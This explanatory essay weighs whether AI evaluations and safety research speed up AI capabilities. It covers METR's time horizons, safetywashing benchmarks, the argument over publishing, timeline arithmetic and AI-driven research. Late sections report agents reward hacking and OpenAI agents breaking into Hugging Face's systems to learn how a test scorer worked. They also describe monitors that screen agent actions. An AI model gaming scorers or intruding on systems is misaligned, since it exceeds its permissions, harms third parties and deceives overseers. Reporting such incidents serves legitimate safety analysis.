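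The post uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how much this might matter. The model succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but on none of the six two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests. METR's curve put its time horizon at 59 minutes. The author suspected that Anthropic had avoided cybersecurity training because the skill is dangerous. If so, a less cautious company could have gained a lot by training its model on a single kind of contest. Small improvements in the raw score also look large on METR's graph. A commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5, though it scored 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 scored 70%.

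OpenAI has said that it targeted both cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering when it trained its Codex models. This is good evidence that a leading developer trains for the skills METR tests, but not that METR's tasks influenced the training. The post's author doesn't claim that they did, because companies have their own reasons to want these skills. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 forum post by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, goes further and claims that laboratories have made higher scores on the graph an explicit goal. It offers no evidence for this, and customer demand for coding agents would explain the same training.

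A researcher on the time-horizon paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons people overrate the measure. If METR chose tasks that nobody was training for, its results would be less vulnerable to this problem, but those tasks might also give developers their first idea of what to train next.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Whether a safety benchmark is a less harmful target depends on what a model has to do to score well. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety, and they tested which benchmarks make this easy.

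They compared each safety benchmark with a capabilities score, the weighted total of a chat model's results on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They first rescaled the results so that a test with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate the total. In a published selection of models, the capabilities scores ranged from −7.6 for a small Qwen model to 4.9 for Mixtral 8x22B.

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to track general capability closely. Some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer, were:

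| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervising stronger AI | 78% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −50% |
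| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, American students' math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams that test much the same skills, correlate at about 82%.

GPQA shows how a dataset made for safety research can also help improve capabilities. Its creators wanted questions hard enough for experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't fully check. But a model can score higher on GPQA simply by knowing more science. Ren and colleagues argue that many of the methods researchers have developed with such datasets are general ways to answer questions better. They also found that people increasingly call work on improving mathematics scores "scalable oversight."

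That criticism applies less to GPQA experiments that keep the model fixed and vary only how people supervise it, because a better result is then evidence about the supervision. Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions last once a benchmark becomes popular. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported scores on part of a social-bias test as a safety result, although that part was included only for comparison with more ambiguous questions. Scores on that part had a 77% correlation with capability.

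The way researchers calculate a score can also make a safety benchmark into a capability test. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration for which lower is better, can be split into two parts:

calibration error + average of p × (1 − p),

where p is the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence. Suppose one model says it is 60% sure of every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, so its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model says it is certain every time and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, which gives a calibration error of 0.1² = 0.01, but its total is only 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. The worse-calibrated model gets the better score because it knows more. Using calibration error alone avoids this.

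WMDP's correlation of −88% means that its questions measure general capability about as closely as QuALITY's do. The correlation is negative only because ignorance is counted as safe. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is unlikely to help with safetywashing, because making a model more capable makes its WMDP score worse. The benchmark can still have spillovers, since someone who wanted a model to know more about pathogens could train it on similar questions and watch the score get worse.

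The study therefore shows which benchmarks could encourage capabilities work if developers try to raise their scores, but not how often developers have tried. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability and look for designs that don't automatically favor stronger models.

### The argument over publishing

In the summer of 2023, ARC Evals published a description of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts, the design of its agents and any detailed account of their strengths and weaknesses. Paul Christiano, who had helped start the group, explained in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* why he thought it should eventually share much more.

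Christiano argued that most of the danger over the next few years came from people being taken by surprise. For example, companies that underestimate their models will spend too little on security, and even a careful company may wrongly believe that its model can't tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to respond mainly to what AI systems could be shown to do. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

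He accepted that the same information could speed up AI by persuading people to invest more or showing researchers what to work on. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing it were 5 to 10 times the harms. For example, if better information cut the risk by 20%, the harm from faster progress would be equivalent to raising the risk by 2 to 4%.

He thought the downside was small partly because of an argument about overhang, that faster progress now would mean slower progress later. He also argued that the people pushing AI forward already work with the models every day, so they learn little from published tests, while officials and other outsiders learn a lot. The most enthusiastic developers were already running short of chips and trained staff, which limited how much extra excitement could achieve. And he thought recent progress had come mostly from scale and efficiency, and had depended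 little on detailed knowledge of what models could and couldn't do.

Christiano had a further reason not to worry about helping people build agents. An agent made of language-model calls works through steps that people can read, and he thought such agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend) appeared. Critics replied that companies would train agents on whole tasks with reinforcement learning, which would make their behaviour harder to check. The critics' forecast has held up better, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and METR has to search its test runs for reward hacks, automatically and by hand. But Christiano's case for publishing test results doesn't depend on agents being safe.

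Others wanted far less publication. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argued that nearly any insight about AI could be harmful once it spreads, because far more people and money go into building powerful AI than into making it safe. Leake concluded that alignment researchers should share their ideas only in private with colleagues they trust. On this view, a result has to help alignment more than it helps capabilities, and even a small effect in the wrong direction is a reason to keep quiet.

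Leake also rejected the idea that informing the public is safe. Some people who learn that AI is powerful will become frightened, but others will decide to build it, and Leake suspected that the builders would do more damage. A single strong enough developer could cause a disaster, and the frightened people would have trouble stopping every developer.

Christiano was right that published tests mainly inform outsiders, but those outsiders include investors. For example, *Measuring is not enough anymore* reports that two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's graph in January 2026 as the exponential curve to bet on. The post compares the graph to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Chip companies came to treat that trend as the pace they had to keep, so each invested enough to stay on it, which helped make the forecast come true.

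The comparison may not hold as well for AI. Gordon Moore co-founded a chip company, while METR doesn't build models. A commenter under the post also pointed out that the graph came out in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the models on its first version. Investors such as Sequoia use the graph to argue for agents, but that doesn't show they would have invested less without it. They were already getting much the same message from laboratories' announcements and products. The post's author concedes that governments may also have learned something useful from the graph.

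Several researchers objected to Leake's advice on other grounds. They argued that good ideas for improving AI are hard to find and that busy laboratories ignore most suggestions without strong experimental evidence. Secrecy also makes it harder for safety researchers to correct one another's mistakes. In one reply's example, ten people work on capabilities for every equally able person who works on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities work would go only about 10% faster. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing and their work slowed by half, the loss would be much larger than any harm secrecy could prevent.

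That calculation assumes that a safety researcher's ideas are no more useful to developers than anyone else's. Critics gave RLHF as a counterexample, although Christiano and others dispute its importance. Evaluation may be another exception, because an evaluator's job is to find out how to get more from a model, while a theorist may never produce anything an engineer can use. The calculation is a good argument against silencing the whole field, but a weaker argument for evaluators publishing their best scaffolds.

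Intermediate policies get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that when publication seems risky, laboratories share their tests privately with other laboratories, governments and outside evaluators. They could then publish a small, partly random selection with transcripts. The random element keeps a company from choosing only flattering examples. Some critics would add that evaluators should never give developers direct access to a test, since developers could practise on it.

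### What evaluators publish now

METR publishes far more than ARC Evals did in 2023. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its analysis code and raw data are public. Some of the tasks are private, so when METR tests an openly released model, it looks for a hosting company that keeps no record of the prompts. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of tasks and measures performance on a separate, larger set, to avoid tuning the scaffold to the tasks used for measurement.

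METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public and METR has an estimate it can defend. Competitors therefore don't learn from METR what an unreleased model can do. But METR doesn't test every model, and testing alone usually takes at least one or two weeks, so the public may use a new model for some time before an estimate appears.

METR has also become more open about its agents. Its 2024 report on GPT-4 described their tools and design, the kind of detail ARC Evals had withheld the year before.

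In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes also released reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, notes that these tests used METR's tasks, the biology research benchmark LAB-Bench, and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The foundation had invited proposals for agent benchmarks in 2023, and it counts the institutes' use of them as a success. The British institute also offers free software for running evaluations, called Inspect, which anyone can use to build and test an agent.

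The laboratories describe their tests for dangerous abilities in system cards, usually in too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. They can be much more open about ordinary performance. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the settings that raised its score on ARC-AGI-3. When developers publish such methods themselves, an evaluator who keeps a general-purpose scaffold secret is unlikely to delay anyone for long. Keeping a method secret probably helps more when it gets a model through one dangerous task, since no company has a commercial reason to publish such a method.

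## How spillovers could shorten timelines, and by how much

A spillover can make AI more capable this year without much changing when very powerful AI arrives. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture argued that even small spillovers matter a lot, because progress compounds. It illustrated this with two exponential curves of AI progress. One gets a small early boost and reaches the point at which someone deploys the first "lethal" AI system much sooner than the other.

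The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the boost in the graph wasn't small, since it equalled all the progress the rest of the field would make in a third to a half of the time left before the red line. He argued that if capabilities grow exponentially, thinking about compounding adds nothing, because the boost saves only the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.

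### A one-off gain or a faster rate

Shah's point follows from a short calculation. Let C(t) be the capability of the best AI systems, and let r(t) be the rate at which ln C grows. Without the spillover, C reaches some threshold at time T. A one-off gain g multiplies C by 1 + g and leaves r(t) unchanged, so ln C is higher by ln(1 + g) at every later date. C now reaches the threshold at an earlier time T′, when ordinary growth would still have had ln(1 + g) to add:

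∫ r(t) dt, from T′ to T, = ln(1 + g).

Over such a short period r(t) hardly changes, so the integral is about r(T) × (T − T′), and the time saved is

T − T′ ≈ ln(1 + g) / r(T).

Suppose capability doubles every 8 months, so its growth rate r is ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087 a month. A 5% gain then saves ln 1.05 / r = 0.049 / 0.087 = 0.56 months, or about 17 days, whether the threshold is one year away or ten. Compounding widens the gap between the capability curves with and without the gain, but the lower curve also climbs faster over time, so it still reaches each level only 17 days after the higher one.

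A lasting rise in the growth rate r saves more time the longer it continues. If r is 1% higher throughout, C reaches a threshold that was 60 months away in 60 / 1.01 = 59.4 months, about 18 days early. If the threshold was 120 months away, the same rise saves about 36 days.

| Spillover | Growth at the threshold | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain of 5% | Doubling every 8 months, as now | 17 days |
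| One-off gain of 5% | Twice as fast as now | 9 days |
| One-off gain of 5% | Half as fast as now | 34 days |
| Growth 1% faster for 60 months | Doubling about every 8 months | 18 days |
| Growth 1% faster for 12 months, then back to normal | Doubling every 8 months | 4 days |

These inputs are only illustrations, because there is no agreed scale of general capability on which to measure a 5% gain. The comparison between the rows matters more than the number of days. The formula assumes that r rises over calendar time, as companies buy more chips and hire more people. If growth instead speeds up because better AI does more of the research, a 5% gain also makes the faster growth start sooner, and in the simplest model of this kind, timelines still shorten by the full 17 days.

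Conjecture defended the graph with an example about money. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and this grows by 20% a year, it becomes much more than $2 billion after ten years (about $12.4 billion). Shah questioned measuring the effect in dollars. Suppose total investment starts at $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year. The extra money is 2% of the total both at the start and after ten years, and ordinary growth makes up that difference in about 40 days at either date.

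The dispute depends on whether a spillover adds a step or changes the rate. Many techniques that safety researchers have published look like steps, and often temporary ones. In the formula, g is the part of the gain that remains at the threshold. If other people would have found a prompting trick within six months, both curves include it by the time they reach a threshold five years away, and the trick saves no time directly. It can still have indirect effects, for example by attracting investors in the meantime.

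Conjecture's argument is stronger when an early result changes what the field works on. It argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 made scaling general-purpose language models the dominant approach, and that without them researchers might have taken a different path, such as splitting problems among many small networks. A result like that could change the growth rate for years, but few alignment methods or capability tests have come close to GPT-3's influence.

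There is a little evidence about how often advances change the rate of progress. In a comment on Conjecture's post, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies long-run trends in technology, described unpublished work on data from AI and other technologies. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which favours steps over changes in rate. However, the dataset was small and probably incomplete, nobody had done rigorous statistics on it, and the trends were mostly exponential to begin with.

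### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Paul Christiano thinks that part of any time lost to a spillover is regained later. If few people work on agents, easy improvements pile up, and companies will find them quickly once they decide to invest. Someone who finds one early leaves less for companies to find later. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he guessed that bringing AI forward by one day in 2023 through better agents would later give back half a day. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

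The formula gives the same answer if outside investment doubles the growth rate by the time of the threshold. A 5% gain puts the field 17 days ahead now but brings the threshold forward by only 9 days, because by then the field would be making the same progress in half the time.

Not every kind of progress can give time back. If everything moves forward by a day, powerful AI arrives exactly a day earlier, so the average time given back across all kinds of progress must be zero. Christiano expected neglected areas to be above zero and areas with heavy investment to be below it. He thought improvements in chips were well below zero, meaning that a day gained there brings powerful AI forward by more than a day. By this reasoning, his guess about agents is less applicable now, because agents were neglected in early 2023 but have since become one of the leading companies' main products.

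Christiano also thought that an extra day would be worth more later than in 2023. He expected technical work on AI risk to increase radically as systems become dangerous, because researchers would be able to study real failures in the lab. He guessed that an extra day with very powerful systems would be about twice as useful as one in 2023. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years earlier.

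Under Christiano's central guesses, a spillover that moves AI forward by a day takes away one day now and gives back half a day later, when a day is worth twice as much, so the loss and gain cancel out. If it gives back 0.9 days, the world gains the equivalent of 0.8 present days. If it gives back nothing, the world loses the full day. Christiano thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, and he didn't conclude that people should speed up AI. He also strongly discouraged anyone from improving agents as a way to make AI safer, because capabilities researchers would do that anyway.

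Conjecture replied that closing an overhang is the same as discovering a capability. It argued that once people know about a technique, developers build it into the next model, and nobody can say in advance which combination of model and technique will be dangerous. GPT-5 might be safe alone but not with "a bunch of other stuff" added. Shah didn't see how this answered Christiano, who agrees that closing an overhang means discovering capabilities. Christiano's claim is about how fast progress will be afterwards.

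Another commenter described a case in which Christiano's argument would clearly succeed. In it, pressing a button makes half of all the remaining research happen at once, then stops research until the field would have reached that point anyway. Everyone would have more time to study the better systems, and powerful AI would arrive no sooner. But real discoveries aren't followed by a pause, and they attract money and suggest further discoveries. At the other extreme, if closing an overhang were the only step left before dangerous AI, closing it early would obviously be bad.

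Regaining the lost time later is most plausible for simple techniques. Christiano said that not having thought of chain of thought is a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, because companies can fix it quickly and without building anything. But how much time is regained also depends on how investors respond to the better system, and his estimate also relies on a guess about that.

### From billions of dollars to weeks

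One critic of RLHF research guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. This estimate covers the effect of the whole release, however much RLHF contributed to its success.

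Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible on such a broad definition of investment. He guessed that a 2% to 5% increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

He didn't show how he converted money into time, but another of his guesses allows a rough check. He thought that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because they would get in one another's way and compete for the same computers. If money works the same way, 2% to 5% more investment would speed up progress by 0.6% to 1.5%. That would save 2 to 5 days over one year and 11 to 27 days over five years. Both results agree with his estimates, but this shows only that his guesses are consistent with one another.

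The critic thought the effect was larger because money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly into building powerful general AI than most AI investment does, and so counted that money as 3 to 5 times as harmful. If the time saved rises in proportion, Christiano's one or two weeks become 3 to 10 weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies, and raised the overall estimate by half after learning how quickly ChatGPT had gained users.

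Much of this disagreement is again about whether the effect is a one-time step or a lasting change in the rate of progress. A single round of extra spending speeds up progress only for a while, but a race may keep every company spending more for many years. Four weeks is a reasonable guess for how much the spending alone shortened timelines, but it could be far too low if ChatGPT started a race that would otherwise have begun much later.

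### How much safety researchers speed things up

Christiano made a similar estimate for safety research as a whole. He expected that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillovers, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He started from the 3% that the same number of capabilities researchers would add, and reduced it because safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress. In the earlier example, growth that was 1% faster for five years saved 18 days.

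To compare this harm with the benefits of safety research, he multiplied three numbers, A × B × C. A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much they speed up capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He used 10% for B and 10 for C, and thought A was 1% or 10%, depending on who counts as a safety researcher.

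| Value of B | Harm as a share of the benefit, if A is 1% | Harm as a share of the benefit, if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, Christiano's guess | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano thought his own figure should be nearer 1%, because capabilities research is less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer. The rest includes better chips, experience with products and the training of new engineers. He also thought that ruling out 30% of safety topics would hurt safety research at least two to four times as much as doing 30% less work on every topic, since the remaining topics would become crowded.

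In Christiano's experience, other people in AI safety often put B at about 100%, and at 1,000% for good alignment work. He agreed that spillovers would be worth thinking about at 100%, and would be a major reason to choose one project over another at 1,000%. Critics defend the higher figures by saying that safety researchers think unusually hard about what advanced AI will look like, so their ideas, such as RLHF, are more useful to developers than an average researcher's. Christiano replied that capabilities researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that the field has repeatedly overrated such ideas compared with spending more money on larger networks.

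The estimates rise much further if they include the founding of companies. Some critics argue that people worried about AI safety did a very significant part of the past decade's capabilities work by helping to create OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano agreed that the most plausible examples of safety-minded people speeding up AI are of this kind, especially OpenAI's training of GPT-3. But the people who trained GPT-3 were deliberately trying to make a more capable model, so their effect on timelines may be large and still be poor evidence of the effect of a researcher who publishes a better test or a way to make models more honest.

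### Whether agents were the safer route

Christiano also worried less about better agents because people could read their steps. In 2023, an agent such as AutoGPT chose each step by predicting what a person would consider a sensible next step. He also argued that good agent designs would let the world reach any given level of AI with weaker models. He worried mainly about a single powerful model trained on results alone, because it might learn to behave well only while people are watching. Developers have less need for such a model when a readable scaffold does more of the work.

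His argument was about agents that people assemble from separate, understandable parts. He said progress on these agents would have little relevance to systems trained end to end, where developers reward a complete attempt based on its result. Developers have since moved a long way toward end-to-end training, as his critics predicted. The steps may still be readable, but the model no longer chooses them only because a person would approve.

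Reward hacking came with this kind of training. When Anthropic's agents worked on an alignment problem, some found ways to score well without solving it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls.

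Part of the argument still holds, because an agent has to act through a scaffold, which can stop an action before it happens. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic screens every action its research agents take before a program carries it out, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000. This is the kind of intervention Christiano had in mind, though the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the screening missed. A developer also has to build and maintain such a monitor, whereas Christiano expected the safety advantage of readable steps to come largely from how the agents worked.

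### Agents that speed up AI research

In 2023, people mostly worried that better agents would attract investment. Since then, agents have begun to do AI research, so a scaffold that lets a model edit files and run tests can also shorten timelines more directly, by helping researchers build the next model. This could increase the rate of progress as well as produce a one-time gain.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times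 as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude improved most at narrow tasks with a clear score. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

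The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen an unproductive direction, and had a model compare the researcher's choice with Claude's suggestion. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was rated better 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement.

By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. That share had risen very fast, from less than 1% in February according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, or from 1% in March according to The Business Times. Raj explains that "leads", on a scale from Epoch AI, means the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

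Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will delay the rest. A shortage of computing power may also become a bigger constraint.

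In August, new security rules cut the computing power that OpenAI's researchers used for experiments on Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which suggests how valuable computing power already is. Slowing one line of research may therefore mostly shift computing power to another.

Safety research benefits from the same agents, but it gets a small share of the resources. In one week in July, it received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven research. When work helped safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, so the true shares may be higher. Safety research may also need less computing power than training a leading model.

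### Whether the loop sustains itself

If better AI speeds up research, and the research leads to better AI, progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. A single large gain isn't enough for this. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a sequence of systems that each make further improvement easier, not for one system that helps produce a better successor.

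Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their model, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (response of the index to better algorithms) > 1.

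They use 1 for the return to research, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third number at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if one extra point makes research more than about 15% more productive, since 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15.

Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain gives a sense of how close AI companies are to 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. To reach 15% per point, researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same period.

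A loop below the threshold can still magnify a spillover. Suppose a better scaffold adds one index point to every later model. At 9% per point, the extra research eventually adds about 0.56 points, those points add another 0.31, and so on. The total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 points. If AI has only doubled productivity, the total is about 1.4 points. Conjecture was partly right about compounding, because a lasting gain in agents can add more than its immediate effect. But the extra gains take time, and the scaffold adds little if competitors would soon have built it anyway.

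The loop may be strongest in work that produces spillovers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in elicitation. An agent can test a thousand prompts far more easily than a thousand new neural network designs. But such improvements may soon run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. An acceleration in these areas could therefore be brief, ending when progress depends on something AI can't yet improve.

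Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem produces more repetition and waste. By contrast, Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, when it used to double every seven. It isn't clear how much of this speedup comes from AI doing research and how much from larger budgets and better training methods.

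The 9% figure could be too high or too low. It rests on people's estimates of their own productivity, which are probably too high, but it also averages over a period when the benefit of each point was rising, so the latest point could already bring a greater benefit. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by measuring how much more their researchers achieve with each new model. For example, Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than the version before it, so by this calculation the loop would have sustained itself if switching to Opus 4.8 had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.
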